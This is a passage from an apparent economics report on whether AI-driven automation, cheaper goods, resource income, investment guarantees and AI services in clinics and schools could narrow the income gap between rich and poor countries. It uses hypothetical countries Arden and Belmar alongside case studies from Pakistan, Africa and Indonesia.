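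The cost of borrowing can also remove about half of the energy advantage. Sunlight is more than twice as strong in Africa as in Germany, so a solar panel produces about twice as much power there. But almost all the cost of solar power is paid upfront, and with the same 5% yearly risk of losing the plant, panels that last 25 years cost about 52% more per year. Power would then be only 24% cheaper than in Germany. If Belmar were in the same position, its product would cost about $99 instead of $89.

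### Minerals and the 5% estimate

Indonesia used its nickel to bring factories into the country. In 2020 it banned exports of raw nickel, which manufacturers need for stainless steel and some batteries, so companies had to build smelters there. Its exports of processed nickel have since grown several times over, though Chinese companies own many of the smelters and the industry has damaged the environment.

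Few countries could copy Indonesia's ban on raw nickel exports. Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, so buyers could not easily go elsewhere. A country that mined 3% of the world's copper and did the same would probably just lose its customers.

Even countries that use their resources well are competing for a small part of the world economy. Owners of natural resources receive roughly 5% of world income, a figure Trammell and Patel take from the economists Maya Eden and Kevin Kuruc. If the least developed countries, with a seventh of the world's people, owned a seventh of these resources, they would earn about 0.7% of world income from them. This is half of what they now produce in total, so it would matter a great deal to them but close little of the gap with rich countries. They already receive part of this income.

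Natural resources' 5% share of income could rise. If automation increased world output tenfold while the supply of copper only doubled, copper would become much more expensive unless manufacturers found substitutes. Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to resources in the very long run, once solar panels and robot factories fill the available land. They see few signs of a rise so far and think the share could stay low for a long time. Countries with land, sun and minerals would gain from a rise, but a country without them could not rely on wages instead.

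### Guarantees for investors

Governments and development banks can reduce the cost of risk by insuring investors against it. The World Bank considers AI infrastructure especially exposed to political risk because owners invest large sums before earning anything, put much of the money in one place and take years to recover it. Data centres have also become military targets. Ukraine's government moved important data to foreign cloud providers in the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and the strikes in the Gulf led insurers to re-examine their policies, which normally exclude war damage.

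Public insurers cover some of the risks that private insurers refuse. Coverage for war and civil unrest made up 75% of the political risk insurance that multilateral institutions issued in fragile and conflict-affected places between 2010 and 2021. In Ukraine, such insurance allowed some foreign investment to continue during the war.

MIGA, the World Bank Group's insurance agency, can also back long-term contracts in which a large customer promises to buy a data centre's services (World Bank, 2026). These contracts address the risk that a data centre in a small, poor country may have too few customers even if nobody attacks it.

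MIGA's guarantees are small compared with what AI companies spend. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025), MIGA issued a record $9.5 billion of new guarantees in the 2025 financial year, less than a third of the cost of Stargate UAE. They covered 44 projects across all industries, eight of them in fragile or conflict-affected places.

Guarantees also do not eliminate the underlying risk, so insurance sold at its full price barely changes an investor's costs. They help most where private insurers refuse to sell cover or charge too much for it. They may also lower the risk itself, because a government that borrows from the World Bank has a reason not to seize a plant that MIGA insures.

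For low-income countries, insuring power plants may be more useful than insuring data centres. In the solar example, removing the extra return that investors demand for risk would cut the cost of electricity by about a third. Cheaper power would help shops, clinics and factories as well as any data centre, and they would still need it if the data centre left. MIGA (2026) has agreed to support up to 23 renewable power and battery projects in Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia. The World Bank Group also plans to double its guarantees for Africa by 2030, and DevelopmentAid's *World Bank Group to double guarantees for Africa* reports that this could bring electricity to 43 million people.

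## Would cheaper goods narrow the gap?

A country that attracts no robot factories or data centres can still buy what they produce, and many optimists about AI and inequality rely on this. They expect automation to cut production costs and competition to turn those savings into lower prices. People in poor countries would gain most, because they spend a larger share of their income on basic goods. The gap in living standards could then narrow even if wages in poor countries stayed the same.

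### An example

Suppose average income is $50,000 in Arden and $2,000 in Belmar, a ratio of 25 to 1, and automation halves the price of some goods. People in Arden spend 20% of their income on those goods, and people in Belmar spend 60%.

Someone in Arden who used to spend $10,000 on the goods now needs only $5,000 for them, so her old purchases cost 90% of what they did. Her $50,000 income buys as much as $55,600 did before (50,000 ÷ 0.9). In Belmar the old purchases cost 70% of what they did, so a $2,000 income buys as much as $2,860 did. The ratio of real incomes falls from 25 to about 19.

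The result changes if Belmar used to make these goods. Suppose it earned 40% of its income by exporting them and cannot cut its own costs. When the price halves, its average income falls by 20%, to $1,600. Automation may also raise incomes in Arden, where most of the machines' owners live. The last row of the table assumes that Arden's incomes rise by half.

| | Arden's real income | Belmar's real income | Relative gap | Absolute gap |
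|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $50,000 | $2,000 | 25 to 1 | $48,000 |
| Some goods halve in price | $55,600 | $2,860 | 19 to 1 | $52,700 |
| Belmar also loses export income | $55,600 | $2,290 | 24 to 1 | $53,300 |
| Arden's incomes also rise by half | $83,300 | $2,290 | 36 to 1 | $81,000 |

Even in the last row, people in Belmar are 14% better off than at the start. The absolute gap grows in every row.

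Price falls can also reduce the ratio by only a limited amount. Even if the goods became free, people in Belmar would still spend 40% of their old budget on other things and people in Arden 80%, so the ratio would fall only to 12.5. Faster growth in Arden can undo the improvement. If Arden's incomes grew two percentage points a year faster than Belmar's, the ratio would return to 25 about 13 years after falling to 19.

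### Which goods get cheaper?

The ratio narrows in the example only because people in Belmar spend a larger share of their income on the goods. If both countries spent 20%, the ratio would stay at 25. If people in Belmar spent 5%, it would rise to about 27.

AI has so far been better at office work than at physical work, and cheaper software, accounting and legal advice save a larger share of income for people and firms that already buy a lot of them. The United States spends about 18% of its GDP on health care and low-income countries around 5%, so AI that made existing care cheaper would also save Americans a larger share of their income. Poor countries would gain mainly by getting care they now go without.

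Food is the largest expense for most poor households, but many of them also grow it. If automated farms in Brazil halved the world price of maize, Malawian families that buy maize would gain, but those that sell it would lose.

Shop prices also fall by less than factory prices. If a shirt costs $5 at the port and $10 in an inland market, halving the port price lowers the market price by only a quarter, even if traders pass on the whole saving. Atkin and Donaldson tracked prices in Ethiopia and Nigeria and found that traders kept most of the benefit when world prices fell, and an even larger share in remote places. If prices fell by a quarter in Belmar and by half in Arden, the income ratio would fall only to about 24.

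### Who keeps the savings?

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value of new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to customers. Innovators kept about 7% at first, but competitors then eroded their extra profit by roughly 20% a year.

Medicines show how much competition matters. In 2000 a year's supply of HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350, and the usual treatment now costs poor countries less than $50. The drugs had never cost close to $10,000 to make, but patients in Africa benefited from the low production cost only when other firms could make them.

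AI companies might keep a larger share than past innovators did. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that digital technologies tend to create natural monopolies, so a few "superstar" firms in a few powerful countries may serve the whole world. AI models are expensive to develop but cheap to run for each additional customer, which makes it hard for small rivals to enter. If sellers kept half the saving in the example, the price would fall by a quarter and the ratio would be about 22. The extra profit would go to Arden's owners, which would widen the gap again.

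So far, competition has quickly pushed down the price of older AI models, though that may not last. A $20-a-month subscription still takes about 12% of the average income in Belmar, compared with about 0.5% in Arden.

### Countries that sell what gets cheaper

A country's terms of trade worsen when the goods that get cheaper are its own exports. In the example, Belmar gains from the price fall as long as it buys more of the goods than it sells. If it earned between about 44% and 60% of its income from them, its people would be better off but would fall further behind Arden. If it earned more than 60%, its people would end up poorer.

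Few manufacturing countries are that specialised. Bangladesh's clothing exports are worth less than a tenth of its GDP, and part of that money pays for imported cotton and fabric. If Belmar earned 9% of its income from the goods, the ratio would be about 20, close to the optimists' figure. If falling prices destroy an export industry, the lost path to growth may do more harm than the immediate loss of income.

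Countries that sell raw materials have more to lose from falling prices. Angola's oil exports are worth roughly 30% of its GDP. If a country earned 30% of its income from oil and spent 5% on fuel, halving the price of both would cut its real income by about 13%.

Korinek and Stiglitz also model a poor country that exports natural resources, which rich countries combine with skilled labour. The exporter's income is the resource share of world output. A new technology lets producers use fewer resources and more skilled labour, so world output rises but the exporter's share of it falls. If the share drops from 20% to 18%, for example, world output has to grow by about 11% for the exporter to break even. In the model, output grows enough to offset the smaller share only if resources are extremely scarce. Otherwise the exporter becomes poorer in absolute terms.

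AI could raise demand for some resources and reduce it for others. According to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), it is likely to increase demand for electricity and for the minerals used in computing and energy equipment. Congo's copper and cobalt might become more valuable, and Angola's oil less valuable. But Congo is already the world's largest cobalt producer and is still one of the poorest countries, so higher prices alone would not guarantee higher incomes for most of its people.

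### How the statistics would record it

Official figures could fail to show much of the narrowing that came from lower prices. PPP rates compare prices in different countries in the same year. If the price of a shirt falls from $10 to $5 in both Arden and Belmar, the shirt still costs the same in both. If people kept spending the same shares of their income on each type of good, a new PPP survey would still give an income ratio of 25.

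The gain would appear in each country's inflation figures, since consumer prices would fall by 30% in Belmar and 10% in Arden. Researchers who start from an old PPP survey and update household incomes with national inflation rates would find that the ratio had fallen to 19. These updated figures compare how much each group's purchasing power has grown, while a new survey compares what people can buy in the two countries at today's prices.

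Many studies of convergence use real GDP per head, which also misses changes in import and export prices. It measures how much a country produces, so cheaper imports do not raise it. If Belmar's factories made the same number of shirts but sold them at half the price, its people would lose a fifth of their income while real GDP stayed the same. Statisticians also publish real gross domestic income, which includes changes in the terms of trade, but few people quote it.

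Automating services in rich countries could even widen the gap at PPP. The income ratio between rich and poor countries is lower at PPP than at market exchange rates because services are cheap in poor countries. If AI made services as cheap in rich countries, the PPP ratio would move towards the market one. People in rich countries would gain the cheap services that only poor countries have now, though nobody in a poor country would be worse off.

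### Who gains from cheap imports?

Trade also lowers prices, so its effects are a guide to what automation might do. In 2016 the economists Pablo Fajgelbaum and Amit Khandelwal estimated what people in 40 countries, 13 of them developing, would lose if their borders closed to trade. In the average country, people on high incomes would lose 28% of their purchasing power and the poorest 10% would lose 63%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Free trade has been good for the poor* (2016). Poorer people buy relatively more imported goods, and trade favoured them in all 40 countries.

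These estimates support the optimists' claim about spending. Trade gives a poor person 2.7 times the purchasing power she would have without it (1 ÷ 0.37), and a rich person 1.4 times. But Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal compared only people within the same country, and they looked at what people buy rather than how they earn their living.

Evidence on earnings is less encouraging. MIT's *Study: Trade can worsen income inequality* describes research that matched individuals' incomes in Ecuador with the country's trade. It reports that income gains from trade were about 7% greater for people at the 90th percentile than for those in the middle, and up to 11% greater for the top 1%. The poorest gained about as much as the middle class. Both findings can be true, because one person can benefit from a cheap imported phone while her employer benefits even more from cheap imported parts.

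### Used clothes and African garment makers

Used clothing costs almost nothing to produce, much as clothing from a fully automated factory might. Charities in rich countries receive more clothes than their shops can sell, and exporters ship the surplus to Africa, where the price mostly covers transport. In 1995, used clothes filled about 16% of the containers on ships taking American exports to the continent.

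*Used-Clothing Donations and Apparel Production in Africa* (Frazer 2008) estimates that used-clothing imports explain roughly 40% of the fall in African clothing production between 1981 and 2000 and 50% of the fall in clothing jobs. A simple comparison could mislead, because a country whose clothing industry was failing for other reasons might import more used clothes. An earlier draft, *The Impact of Used-Clothing Imports on Apparel Production in Africa*, addresses this by predicting each country's imports from factors its garment makers could not affect, such as its distance from the donor countries and those countries' total used-clothing exports. Most people who donated clothes did not know the clothes would go abroad, so they were not responding to conditions in Africa.

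The 40% figure may still be too high, because other changes could explain some of the effect that Frazer attributes to used clothes. Cheap new clothes from Asia led people in rich countries to give away more of their old ones, but also competed with African factories. Many African governments cut their tariffs in the same period, and falling incomes left people there with less to spend.

Frazer did not measure how much buyers gained, because household surveys did not separate used clothes from new ones. Their gain could easily exceed the local industry's loss. If a used shirt costs $3 and a local one costs $8, of which $4 is wages and profit, the buyer saves $5 and the local industry loses at most $4. The country gains overall even if the garment workers find no other work. This calculation leaves out what local workers and managers would have learned from making clothes, as those in Bangladesh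 did at Desh Garments.

Governments that try to protect their garment makers can face pressure from exporters. In 2016 Rwanda and its neighbours agreed to phase out imports of used clothes. American exporters complained, and the United States threatened to withdraw the countries' trade preferences. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda backed down, but Rwanda kept its higher tariffs and in 2018 lost the right to export clothing to the United States duty-free.

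### Solar panels in Pakistan and Africa

Solar panels are a much better example for the optimists. Chinese manufacturers built more capacity than the world needed and cut prices until many of them were losing money, so competition passed on more than the whole saving in production costs to buyers.

Jones, Imran and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The solarisation of Pakistan's energy economy* that small solar systems bought by homes, farms and businesses supplied 10% of the country's electricity in the 2023 financial year and 28% in 2025. Customers installed 27 gigawatts in two years, as much capacity as all the coal, gas and oil plants operating in Pakistan. Home solar with a medium-sized battery costs about half as much per unit as grid power and a sixth as much as power from a diesel generator.

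Most of the new power met previously unmet needs. Electricity use rose by 21% in two years, as families ran fans and air conditioners they could not afford to run before. The share of irrigation wells powered by solar rose from almost nothing in 2022 to 61% in 2025, and the number of wells grew by 16%. Cheap pumping may also drain the groundwater farmers depend on.

Pakistan had no large solar industry, so imported panels took sales mainly from foreign suppliers of oil and gas. By February 2026, solar power had saved the country more than $12 billion in fuel imports, or about $50 per person. Business Recorder's *Pakistan imported 50 gigawatt solar panels worth $18bn in five years* (2026) puts the cost of the panels at almost $18 billion, but they should keep producing electricity for decades.

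The effect on incomes is harder to see. Pakistan's GDP grew by 5.2% over the two years in which its electricity use grew by 21%. The population grows by roughly 2% a year, so income per head rose by only about 1% over the period. The country was recovering from a debt crisis, and nobody knows how its economy would have done without solar. Still, solar there was among the fastest-spreading cheap technologies anywhere, and it did not produce fast catch-up growth within two years.

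The benefits also went mainly to better-off Pakistanis. Only 18% of households have solar, and most of these have higher incomes, although nearly three-quarters are in rural areas. The Payne Institute's *Pakistan's Solar Surge* reports that 38% of low-spending households and 88% of high-spending ones have adopted it. Both rates are far above 18%, so the survey probably covered a different set of households, but it shows the same divide. Solar is cheap to run but expensive to buy, so a family without savings or a loan cannot buy a panel even if it would pay for itself.

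Business Recorder reports that power has become more expensive for people who stay on the grid. When customers leave, those who remain must cover the fixed cost of power stations and lines. If sales fell by 20%, the fixed cost per unit would rise by 25%. But Jones and colleagues found that grid generation fell by only 3% in the two years, so lost sales probably explain only a small part of the increase so far.

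Africa is further behind, but its solar installations are growing quickly. The think tank Ember estimates that the continent installed 12 gigawatts in 2025 and will install 17 in 2026, according to Down To Earth's *Africa’s solar boom is bigger than official statistics reveal* (2026). Ember expects installations to more than double in 19 countries and to grow more than sixfold in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The 2026 estimate is about 11 watts per person, compared with more than 50 a year in Pakistan during its boom.

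The estimates rely on Chinese export records, because about three-quarters of the capacity added between 2023 and 2025 was in small systems that governments rarely count. The International Energy Agency's figure for 2025 was only 6.2 gigawatts. The true total is uncertain, since some exported panels sit in warehouses or go on to other countries. China has shipped 58 gigawatts to Africa since 2017, while an industry association counts only 23 in operation (Amoah and Bazilian, *Africa's Solar Inflection Point*, 2026).

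African buyers spent $2.4 billion on solar panels in the year to June 2026, about what it would have cost to run diesel generators for three months, according to BusinessTech's *South Africa is still the solar king, but its crown is slipping* (2026). That is a large saving for people who used generators. But about 563 million Africans have no electricity, and Semafor's *China’s solar panel exports to Africa surged in 2025* (2026) reports that solar still provides less than 5% of the continent's power. Africans benefit from cheap panels and power, but most of the factory jobs are in China.

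### AI in clinics and schools

Some of the cheapest new products are AI services, and researchers have begun to test them in poor countries. One trial in Kenya tested AI Consult, a tool that alerts clinicians to possible mistakes in their notes and decisions, with more than 9,600 patients at 16 primary care clinics. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians with the tool made better decisions and kept better notes, but that their patients did not do significantly better in the short term. According to ReachMD, a medical education site, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

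This is weaker evidence against the tool than it sounds. Chance alone could have shifted the difference in failure rates by about half a percentage point either way. So few treatments failed that preventing a fifth of the failures would have lowered the rate by only 0.4 percentage points, which the trial could easily have missed. Better decisions might also matter more for serious or long-lasting illnesses, which a 14-day measure mostly leaves out. The tool did lower spending on antibiotics.

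The results in schools look stronger. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes a trial of the company's AI tutor with 1,763 pupils at 12 junior secondary schools. It reports that after eight weeks, pupils who used the tutor had gained the equivalent of 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in mathematics. The researchers registered their plan in advance (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026), which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

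Google was testing its own product, and "years of progress" can make a moderate gain look large. In a similar six-week trial in Nigeria, pupils used a chatbot to practise English in twelve after-school sessions with a teacher present. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 59% of her peers. This was equivalent to 1.5 to 2 years of schooling because pupils in these schools normally learn so little in a year. It is still a good result for six weeks, if the gain lasts.

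Both school trials took place where pupils had computers and electricity, which many African schools lack. Pupils in rich countries can use the same tutors, so the gap in learning would narrow only if the tutors helped more in places with few good teachers. That is plausible, but a trial in one country cannot test it.

### Less poverty and more inequality

Coefficient Giving argues, against the optimists, that if incomes in poor countries stay low, people there will have little money to buy AI's products, however cheap they become. The force of this objection depends partly on how far prices fall, since halving a product's price helps a buyer as much as doubling the money she has to spend on it. But the objection is strong for anything that does not get cheaper. Automation cannot make more land near a growing city, and a government with a small tax base will still struggle to pay nurses.

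The reply is stronger as a point about inequality than about poverty. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day at PPP. Suppose a woman in Belmar lives on $2.50 a day and spends 60% of it on goods that halve in price. Her income now buys what $3.57 bought before, so she is no longer extremely poor, whatever happens to incomes in Arden. If she also lost a fifth of her income because her employer exported those goods, she would have the equivalent of $2.86 and still be extremely poor.

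Mobile money shows how a cheap service can reduce poverty without much catch-up growth. Rethink Priorities notes that M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone, reduced poverty and helped families cope with shocks. Evidence that it raised productivity across the economy is much weaker, because most people used it for payments rather than to build up savings or equipment. Rethink Priorities expects many of AI's benefits in health and farming to follow this pattern.

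The Argument raises a more hopeful possibility, that AI could make education, health care and infrastructure planning so cheap that poor countries could develop by selling to their own people. One reader commented that communities could pool their money to buy a few robots and use the earnings to buy more. That plan depends on finding customers. A village workshop that doubled its output would soon run out of local buyers, and in foreign markets it would compete with other producers that use robots.

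Cheaper machines could still help more than cheaper shirts, because they raise future income as well as current consumption. In the formula that Lucas used, halving the price of machines would double the return on buying them. Firms would keep investing until the return fell back to its old level, which would raise output per worker by about 59%. But Arden's firms could buy machines at the same lower price, so its output per worker would also rise by about 59%. The income ratio would narrow only if machine prices fell further in Belmar than in Arden, for example because Belmar also cut its import duties or the cost of getting machines from the port to the factory.
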